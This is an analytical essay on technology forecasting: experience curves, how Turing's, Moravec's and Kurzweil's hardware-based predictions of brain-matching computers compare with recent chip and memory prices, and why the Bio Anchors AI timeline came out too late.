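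Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(rt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wrt), which is Moore's law with a drift of −w × r. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures needed to check this for DRAM. Each doubling of cumulative production came with a 38 percent fall in price (w = 0.68), and cumulative production grew by 89 percent a year (r = 0.634). Multiplying w by r gives a yearly fall of 0.43 in the natural log of price, very close to the 0.45 measured directly from prices.

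Uneven production would help to tell the laws apart, but cumulative production adds up many years, which smooths out most of the ups and downs. By a formula that Lafond and colleagues derive, the growth of DRAM's cumulative production should fluctuate only about half as much from year to year as the growth of its annual production.

Moore's law and Wright's law forecast about equally well in tests on past data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law slightly behind, mainly at long horizons. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

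Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, treating Wright's law as a random process like the one for Moore's law. Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better, even though they used the actual production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, which adds another source of error.

The laws give different forecasts if production growth changes. If cumulative production of DRAM grew by only 20 percent a year, Wright's law, with w at 0.68, would forecast a price fall of 12 percent a year, or 3.5-fold in a decade. Moore's law would still forecast a 90-fold fall. But we can't tell from past data whether faster production causes lower costs, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

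The Second World War is better evidence, because the armed forces ordered weapons according to need rather than price, and production rose steeply and then fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied US military production, including data on more than 500 products. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Overall, experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If computing is similar, slower growth in chip production would slow the fall in costs without stopping it. But chips are very different from wartime vehicles, and the effect of experience varied a lot even among the military products.

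### Would more information narrow the range?

Farmer and Lafond expected data on production, research spending and patents to improve on their simple method. The evidence so far is discouraging, at least for electronics. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to forecast when the best components on sale would improve substantially. They tracked 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. Forecasts that added information about the range of products and the competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts from the past record of the best products alone.

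They also found that progress came in bursts. When they looked more closely at 29 of the capabilities, 78 percent of the periods of rapid improvement lasted only one year. A drift estimated from a few years may include a burst or miss one, which is another reason to distrust it.

Asking experts doesn't seem to work better. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues found that experience curves had forecast the cost of energy technologies more accurately than experts had. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

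### Which technologies are in the sample?

The error formula is only as reliable as the sample behind it, and that sample favours technologies that kept improving. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive on average. Dropping them was reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond tested for improvement over each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The test would probably have removed a technology that improved for ten years and then got worse for ten, along with the large errors it would have caused.

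The records are also just the ones that were available. Many are for chemicals and come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book about falling costs, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of raw materials. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, acknowledge that the sample is probably strongly biased.

Error estimates for long-range forecasts depend on very few technologies. A 20-year hindcast from five yearly changes needs 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 technologies have that many. Going by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, there are 121 hindcasts of exactly 20 years, including 54 for American milk and 25 for transistors and DRAM combined. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight didn't change their results much, but equal weighting can't make up for the lack of long records.

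Fast-improving technologies are also more volatile. In Farmer and Lafond's data, volatility is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If a technology improves at 0.07 a year and has the volatility typical for that rate, its ten-year range therefore equals between eight and nine years of progress in either direction. For DRAM, which improved more than six times as fast, the range is about seven years, so predicting when it would reach a given price was only slightly easier.

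Famous trends raise a further problem, because people usually hear about a trend only after it has lasted a long time. Suppose 100 technologies all have a true drift of −0.30 and DRAM's volatility. After 20 years, luck alone would make the fastest of them appear to have a drift of about −0.51. Extending its trend would give a forecast of a 170-fold fall over the next decade, but the true median is 20-fold. The formula's error bars don't correct for this, because they are calculated as if the forecaster had chosen the technology without looking at its record.

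Farmer and Lafond say that several of the 53 technologies did change course, and that the hindcasts include the resulting errors. These breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For a technology picked at random from their sample, this is a good answer to the objection that trends can break. Setting θ to match the errors widens the ranges partly because of these breaks.

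It is less convincing for computer hardware, which accounts for only four of the 53 technologies: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. DRAM and disk prices have since landed outside even the wider ranges, and the cost of a transistor may have stopped falling around 2012. Averaging over many technologies makes such breaks look rare, but engineers can sometimes see that a technology is approaching a limit. When they can, its error bars should extend further towards slow progress than the formula gives.

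## Did hardware match the human brain when forecasters said it would?

Moravec's forecasts of processing power came true on time or early, but Kurzweil's did not. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computation Kurzweil had expected it to buy by the early 2020s. Memory is even further behind. By 2000, ordinary computers had the storage Turing thought a program would need to play his imitation game well, but no program is known to have played it well enough until 2025. Plausible estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000, so reaching one of them is weak evidence of what a machine can do.

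### Calculating the date

Anyone who dates human-level machines from hardware needs three numbers: the computing power required, the power available now at an acceptable price, and the doubling time D. Solving the doubling formula for time gives

years to go = D × log₂(required / available).

If matching the brain requires a million times the computing power available, hardware has to double about 20 times, which takes 40 years at a two-year doubling time. At that rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years, however long the wait. Two forecasters whose estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 1,000 would therefore give dates only 20 years apart. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so if hardware doubles every three years instead of two, the 40 years become 60.

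AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) applies this formula using a range of values for each input. The resulting dates range from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Most of that spread comes from the slowest growth rate considered, 16 percent a year. At the fastest rate, 78 percent, the same hardware figures give dates from about 4 years in the past to 11 years in the future.

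The acceptable price matters just as much. AI Impacts allowed $2.6 million, the cost of paying someone $100 an hour around the clock for three years. Moravec and Kurzweil usually allowed $1,000. This 2,600-fold difference equals about 23 years of progress at a two-year doubling time.

### Turing's billion bits

Turing (1950) proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers with roughly a billion bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

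Turing's storage figure of a billion bits was partly a guess about the brain. Published estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that most of it held visual memories, which the imitation game doesn't need. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, stored about 165,000 bits, so reaching a billion required fewer than 13 doublings, or one every four years.

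Storage grew much faster than that. A home computer bought in 2000 typically had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory, and 128 megabytes is just over a billion bits. Its hard disk held at least 80 times as much.

The game took longer. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran it in Turing's three-party form with nearly 500 participants and first released their results in 2025. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports how often interrogators took each program for the person:

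| Program | Chosen as the human | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a character | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without a character | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Turing's threshold was 70 percent in the last column, so both newer models passed even without being told to play a character. His forecast was about 25 years too early, or slightly less if an older model that nobody tested this way could also have passed. But the threshold is not very demanding, since ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, missed it by only seven percentage points.

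The models that passed used far more hardware than Turing expected. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. That is 6,500 times his figure, though well inside the range he quoted for the whole brain. A smaller model might also pass, so this ratio is an upper limit on his error.

Turing was much further off about speed. He thought computers probably didn't need to get any faster. Llama does about 800 billion operations for each token. The earliest electronic computers did a few thousand calculations a second, so they would have taken roughly nine years to produce one token.

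Turing was more accurate about the method. He thought the problem was mainly one of programming, and calculated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the work in fifty years. Because that was so slow, he suggested writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and teaching it. Language models also get most of their abilities from training rather than from rules programmers wrote.

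### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists knew what it does, and robot vision programs did something similar. His calculation has three steps:

1. The retina sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
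2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

For memory, he assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 100 million megabytes in total. Computers had historically had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. His estimates of the brain's memory and speed had the same ratio, which he took as a sign that both were about right.

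The third step is the weakest. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly specialised tissue and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He preferred to compare neuron counts, which would make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. This smaller ratio makes Moravec's figure too high by a factor of 10 to 100, although Sandberg concluded that it was too low. His separate estimate, based on signals between groups of cells in the cortex, was 100 times higher than Moravec's.

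Moravec replied that volume is the better measure because one large neuron can do the work of many small ones. But he described the retina as less than a centimetre square, when it covers about 11 square centimetres. With that area and the thickness he gave, the brain would be only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and his estimate would fall almost 40-fold.

Moravec cited chess as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that share, and many other values would have seemed just as plausible.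 Chess programs on ordinary phones have since beaten grandmasters, so the computing power required also depended on the software of 1997.

### Did Moravec forecast human-level AI by 2010?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure. He wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Critics say the book forecast human-level AI by 2010, but defenders are right that its forecast for that year covered only the hardware.

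But the book did forecast human-level AI for a later date, around 2028 or 2038 at the latest. One heading reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", and Moravec expected that in half a century robots would see and move about as well as people and reason far better. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) summarised the earlier book as placing humanlike performance in $10,000 computers in forty years.

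Moravec's earliest forecasts had much shorter timescales. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating in 1974 that the brain did about a trillion operations a second. He thought a crash programme costing a few billion dollars might match that in ten years by connecting a million microprocessors. By the end of the decade he had given up on such a programme and expected a supercomputer to have the power in about 20 years. His estimate of the computing power required then rose tenfold with each of his two books, though faster growth in computing offset part of the increase.

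| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer | about 2000 | by 1998 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | by 2030 | by early 2023 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s | about 2026 |

The 2004 machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. The figures in the last two rows are for 16-bit operations on AI chips, which favours Moravec.

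### Processing and memory at 2026 prices

Epoch AI measures chip performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By that measure, each dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second, which is about 88 trillion 16-bit operations a second for $1,000. At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year, that figure would have passed Moravec's 100 trillion in the spring of 2026. Adjusting his $1,000 for inflation since 1997 raises it to about $2,000 and moves the date to around the end of 2024.

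Ordinary processors are still far below the target. A 16-core desktop chip running at 5.7 GHz completes 91 billion cycles a second. At one to six instructions per cycle, that is roughly 90,000 to 550,000 MIPS.

| | Target for $1,000 | What $1,000 bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 16-bit arithmetic | 100 trillion a second | 88 trillion (end of 2025) | met in about 2026 |
| Desktop processor | 100 million MIPS | at most about 0.5 million | at least 180 times short |
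| DRAM | 100,000 gigabytes | 67 gigabytes (third quarter of 2026) | 1,500 times short |
| Hard disks | 100,000 gigabytes | about 71,000 gigabytes (2022) | almost met, but far too slow |

The arithmetic performance of AI chips is the fairer test of the processing forecast, because Moravec's calculation starts from a program that does the same simple work on every part of an image, and graphics processors are good at that kind of work. However, the Epoch AI figure covers only the chip, and a complete computer with the same power costs more. A buyer also can't purchase just $1,000 worth of a chip.

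The memory forecast failed badly. The shortage explains only part of this, because even at the earlier price of $3 a gigabyte, $1,000 would have bought only 1/300 of the target. If prices fell 36 percent a year, as they did on average in Farmer and Lafond's long DRAM record, closing the 1,500-fold gap would take about 16 years. At the pace of the last decade, it would never close. Hard disks are cheap enough, but Moravec wanted a machine that could read its whole memory in about a second, and a large disk takes most of a day.

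Moravec's rule of one megabyte of memory per million instructions per second (MIPS) no longer holds. Nvidia's H100 has only one megabyte for every 12,000 million 16-bit operations it does per second. Judged by processing speed alone, a $1,000 machine in 2026 matched Moravec's estimate for the human brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory.

### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

Kurzweil used a different method in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and assumed that every connection could do 200 calculations a second. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars to reach it in 2019. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* points out that the book's timeline gives the price as $1,000, though the fourfold difference is only two doublings.

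His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶. An appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a date of about 2023 for when $1,000 would buy that much computing power, while a list of his predictions in Computerwoche gives 2020.

The 1999 forecast failed, but the size of the miss depends on what counts as a calculation. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro. Counting one operation per clock cycle gives about 3 billion a second, almost 7 million times too few. The same article gives 11 trillion FLOP/s for a more expensive version, about 1,800 times too few. An Nvidia V100, an AI chip of the time, did about 100 trillion FLOP/s for roughly $10,000. Kurzweil's $4,000 was worth about $6,000 after inflation, which would have bought 60 trillion FLOP/s at that price, still more than 300 times too few.

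The 2005 forecast can be checked against recent prices. The 32-bit row uses the list prices of Nvidia's best gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, because these cards give more 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than AI chips do.

| Operations counted | Shortfall in early 2023 | Shortfall at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 190-fold | 190-fold |
| 16-bit | 290-fold | 110-fold |
| 8-bit | 140-fold | 57-fold |
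| Single bits | 18-fold | 7-fold |

Adjusting $1,000 for inflation since 2005 would reduce these shortfalls by a factor of about 1.6, which isn't enough to make the forecast correct. The hardware falls short even if every bit is counted as a separate calculation.

Kurzweil had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but it didn't. By the threshold formula, closing a 110-fold shortfall would take about 12 more years at the recent doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, so $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations a second around 2037. For 32-bit operations, the date would be about 2044, using the doubling time of 2.46 years in *Trends in GPU price-performance*.

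According to *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicted in both earlier books that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a later date than his hardware forecast. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* says he also bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by then. The bet requires interviews lasting hours, so the 2025 results from five-minute tests don't settle it. But his ability forecast is clearly holding up better than the hardware forecast it was based on.

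### How much computation does a brain do?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks with the right software. This could be less than it takes to imitate the brain's workings. He consulted more than 30 experts, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra used the results in the Bio Anchors report.

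Carlsmith's preferred method counts signals in the brain. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives on average 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses, or spikes, a second. At one FLOP per spike, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. More complicated models of signalling and learning raise the top of the range to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

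Kurzweil's forecast of the date failed partly because he set the target too high, mainly by assuming 200 calculations a second at every connection. The brain's energy supply makes such a high rate of firing very unlikely. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, Kurzweil's own method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which $1,000 would have bought by about 2026.

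Other evidence points to much higher estimates. One team trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers and about 20 billion FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. When the team removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith gave the seven-layer result limited weight because it was new and a smaller network might also have worked. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Landauer's limit it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which sets a ceiling not far above the team's figure.

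At the end of 2025, these estimates implied very different prices for the chips:

| Estimate of the brain | Cost in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low end of Carlsmith's range) | $110 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | $1,100 |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | $11,000 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | $110,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | $1.1 million |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance of needing more) | $11 billion |

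Going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ takes about 13 doublings, or about 27 years at a two-year doubling time. Because estimates of the brain's computing power span that range, hardware will have matched the brain under some respectable estimate at almost any date from the 2010s to the 2040s. The success of Moravec's forecast for the 2020s therefore supports his hardware trend, but it doesn't show that his estimate of the brain was right.

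Hardware has probably already matched the human brain by AI Impacts' standard, which compares the hardware's hourly cost with human wages. Chips worth $11,000, running continuously for three years, cost about 43 cents an hour before electricity.

### What matching the hardware predicted about ability

Hardware that met Moravec's 1988 requirement was available in 2004, but nothing like a human-level machine followed. Adequate hardware hasn't been enough to simulate a far simpler animal either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reports that nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and that computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

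Machines also gained abilities before cheap hardware reached the forecast level. GPT-4.5 passed Turing's threshold when $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the processing power Kurzweil thought necessary. This was possible partly because companies run such models on expensive machines shared by many users, and partly because conversation takes less arithmetic than most brain estimates suggest. At ten tokens a second, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 trillion FLOP/s, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. That much processing power cost under $100 at the end of 2025. The 810 gigabytes of memory for the model's parameters would cost about $12,000 at the average DRAM price of late 2026.

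Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train. Moravec anticipated the difference in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy the results. But he based his forecast dates only on the computing power needed to run the finished mind.

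Moravec's stronger claim was that progress in AI follows the hardware researchers can afford. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes how AI projects used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so a typical program had about 1 MIPS for thirty years. From 1990 the power available doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Chess programs improved throughout because computer companies kept lending their best machines to run them.

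The economist Robin Hanson objected that if computing power determines how fast AI advances, funders should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a rough model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in 20 years. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have enough computing power after 14 years, but he doubted that so few people could do all the necessary trial and error.

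Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked his examples from fields that obviously need fast computers, such as vision and speech. Many researchers had chosen other problems because they thought progress there was limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines wouldn't supply.

Later progress supports Moravec on this point, though not quite for the reason he gave. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by training on large amounts of text, so computing power now helps to supply the knowledge that Hanson's researchers expected to write by hand. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Training still requires data and good methods, so hardware alone doesn't determine how fast AI improves.

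Moravec underestimated how much people would spend on computers for AI. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to making one artificial person when human workers were so cheap, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines. But a company can copy a trained model and sell its work to millions of customers, which justifies much larger spending. The computing power researchers could afford therefore grew much faster than its price fell.

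Abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec forecast. He matched animal brains to rising computer power and expected robots with the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, followed at ten-year intervals by those of a mouse, a monkey and a human, with humanlike reasoning coming last, around 2040. Instead, programs could hold a convincing conversation by 2025, while the multipurpose robots he had expected by 2010 were still rare.

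## Why did AI timelines built on computing trends come out too late?

The best-known of these forecasts, the Bio Anchors report of 2020, gave a median date near 2050 for AI that would transform the world. It got chip prices and spending roughly right, but it assumed that better training methods would make each FLOP only about 30 percent more productive every year. The real gain was about threefold a year. Correcting that rate alone moves the date in a simple version of the calculation from 2042 to 2033. The report may also have set the compute requirement too high, but nobody can check that until such an AI exists. Cheaper chips, the trend that earlier forecasters relied on, account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute.

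### How Bio Anchors reached 2050

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked only when a computer could run a mind, not when anyone could afford to train one. In Cotra's model, training becomes affordable when

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ compute required with 2020 methods.

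The left side is the effective compute of the largest training run. Nobody knew the right side, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes them:

| Anchor | What training has to match |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation a brain does during childhood |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from very short tasks |
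| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network, learning from longer tasks |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, learning from the longest tasks |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome, learning from long tasks |
| Evolution | the computation done by all animals since the first neurons |

For the neural network anchors, the training compute required is roughly F × H × D. F is the FLOP/s needed to run the network, H is the number of seconds it must run for each round of feedback on its performance, and D is the number of rounds needed. Changing H from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude.

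The anchors are very far apart. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 18 years, a few times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The evolution anchor is far larger, and nematode worms account for most of it. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution, which ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Its middle was near 10³⁵, about twelve orders of magnitude more than was used to train GPT-3.

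She then forecast how fast effective compute would grow. A rough reconstruction shows how her forecasts close a gap of that size in about 32 years:

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Gain from 2020 to 2052 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | halves every 2.5 years | 3.9 orders of magnitude |
| Algorithmic progress | about 30% a year | 3.6 |
| Spending on the largest run | $20 million, rising to 1% of US GDP (about $500 billion) | 4.4 |
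| Total | | 11.9 |

The model's median was about 2052. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the model gave a 46 percent chance of enough compute by 2050, and that Cotra's own overall median was 2050. She moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

### Which inputs were wrong?

The blogger Scott Alexander scored Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using Epoch AI data that John Crox had collected for a similar review. Alexander found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. He reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in training compute with threefold algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

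The appearance of 3.6 in both places is suspicious, but the expected figure is about right for the early 2020s. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, or 2.2-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.32 for cheaper chips and 1.3 for better algorithms gives about 3.8.

The effect of each error is easiest to see if effective compute grows at a constant rate from GPT-3 until it has risen by twelve orders of magnitude:

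| Rates used | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Training compute corrected | 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 2.8 × 3.0 = 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's median because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, doubling about every two years until 2040. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth. At the corrected rates, AI companies would have covered just over half of the twelve orders of magnitude by the end of 2026, compared with a little over a quarter at the expected rates.

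Cotra forecast the level of spending more accurately than its growth rate. Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about two and a half times the estimated training cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year. But her forecast started too high, and costs have since grown faster than she expected. If costs keep growing several-fold a year while her forecast grows 1.4-fold, the spending input will soon be badly wrong too.

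### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

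A halving every 16 months is a gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered this to roughly 30 percent because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on an AI that doesn't exist yet. She also thought such an AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. This adjustment explains only about a third of her error on a logarithmic scale. Without it, she would still have assumed 1.7-fold progress a year instead of threefold.

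The rest of the error came from the data. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard for the methods of the time. Matching a 2012 classifier was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings in compute.

In chess, too, the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the standard of play used to compare them. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. The modern program needed about 50 times less computation to reach the 1995 standard, while modern hardware made computation far more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware mattered much more for reaching that standard. Software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because Fritz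 could hardly reach it on any amount of hardware.

This makes the "threefold a year" figure less reliable than it sounds. Effective compute treats a better method as if it multiplied the hardware, which works only while the old method still improves with more computation. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. It couldn't, so no multiplier describes the difference between them. The researcher Mark Xu replied that each method has a range of computation in which it keeps improving, and that new methods mostly extend the range. If so, a steady multiplier is a fair summary over a few years, but over three decades it holds only if researchers keep finding new methods at a steady rate.

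### Was the requirement too high as well?

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. Once AI can do some of the work of AI research, algorithms and chips improve faster, which lets AI do more of it. Davidson linked effective compute to the share of economic tasks that AI could perform. In his central estimate, going from 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 percent to 100 percent takes another four.

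According to Alexander, Davidson's version moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's corrected growth rates then moved it to 2030. That would mean faster growth explains the whole change, but Crox's own account is more complicated. He started from a date of 2040 and made two changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
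| Full automation needs 2 × 10³² FLOP, not 10³⁶ | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is Crox's average over faster and slower scenarios. Lowering the requirement changed the forecast more than correcting the growth rates did, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's gap to work out how much more compute full automation would take. He considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to support with data.

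Alexander's conclusion that one bad parameter ruined the forecast is too strong. At 3.6-fold growth a year, overestimating the computation needed to train the AI by a factor of 10,000 delays the forecast date by about seven years. Other critics have kept Cotra's growth rates and reached a median near 2030 just by choosing a lower requirement. Unlike growth rates, which we can measure every year, this requirement becomes known only when somebody trains the AI.

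The corrected date matches current expectations, which Alexander also counts in the model's favour. This is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be, because those expectations are forecasts too, and many of the people who hold them have read Bio Anchors.

### Did chip prices fall as expected?

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* objected early on that the report's hardware forecast was too optimistic. It cited an estimate that prices had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and attributed this slow pace to the end of Dennard scaling. It gave about an 80 percent chance that Cotra's predicted dates for hardware milestones would prove too early.

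Cotra knew about the slowdown. She gave more weight to the faster trend because it had lasted much longer and had continued through changes of technology. An adviser had told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a big improvement on the V100. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold as chipmakers designed chips specifically for AI.

So far her forecast has been slightly too pessimistic for AI chips. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much each year, compared with 1.22 times if it halves every 3.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 1.49 for AI chips since 2023. A reader of the objection had argued that specialised chips and less precise numbers would make the price of computation fall faster for AI than in general. Those gains are partly one-off, so the objection could still be right about later decades.

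Over 32 years, the slower rate gives about 3.7 fewer doublings, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. At the average growth in the reconstruction above, that would have delayed the median date by only about three years.

The same critic argued more convincingly that Cotra's final distribution was too narrow, because she used a whole distribution for the compute requirement but single numbers for prices, algorithms and spending. The critic expected that correcting this would make the distribution wider and later. Another reader pointed out that a wider distribution also makes early dates more likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise called the model overconfident and expected faster algorithmic progress. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance of a date as early as today's median forecast.

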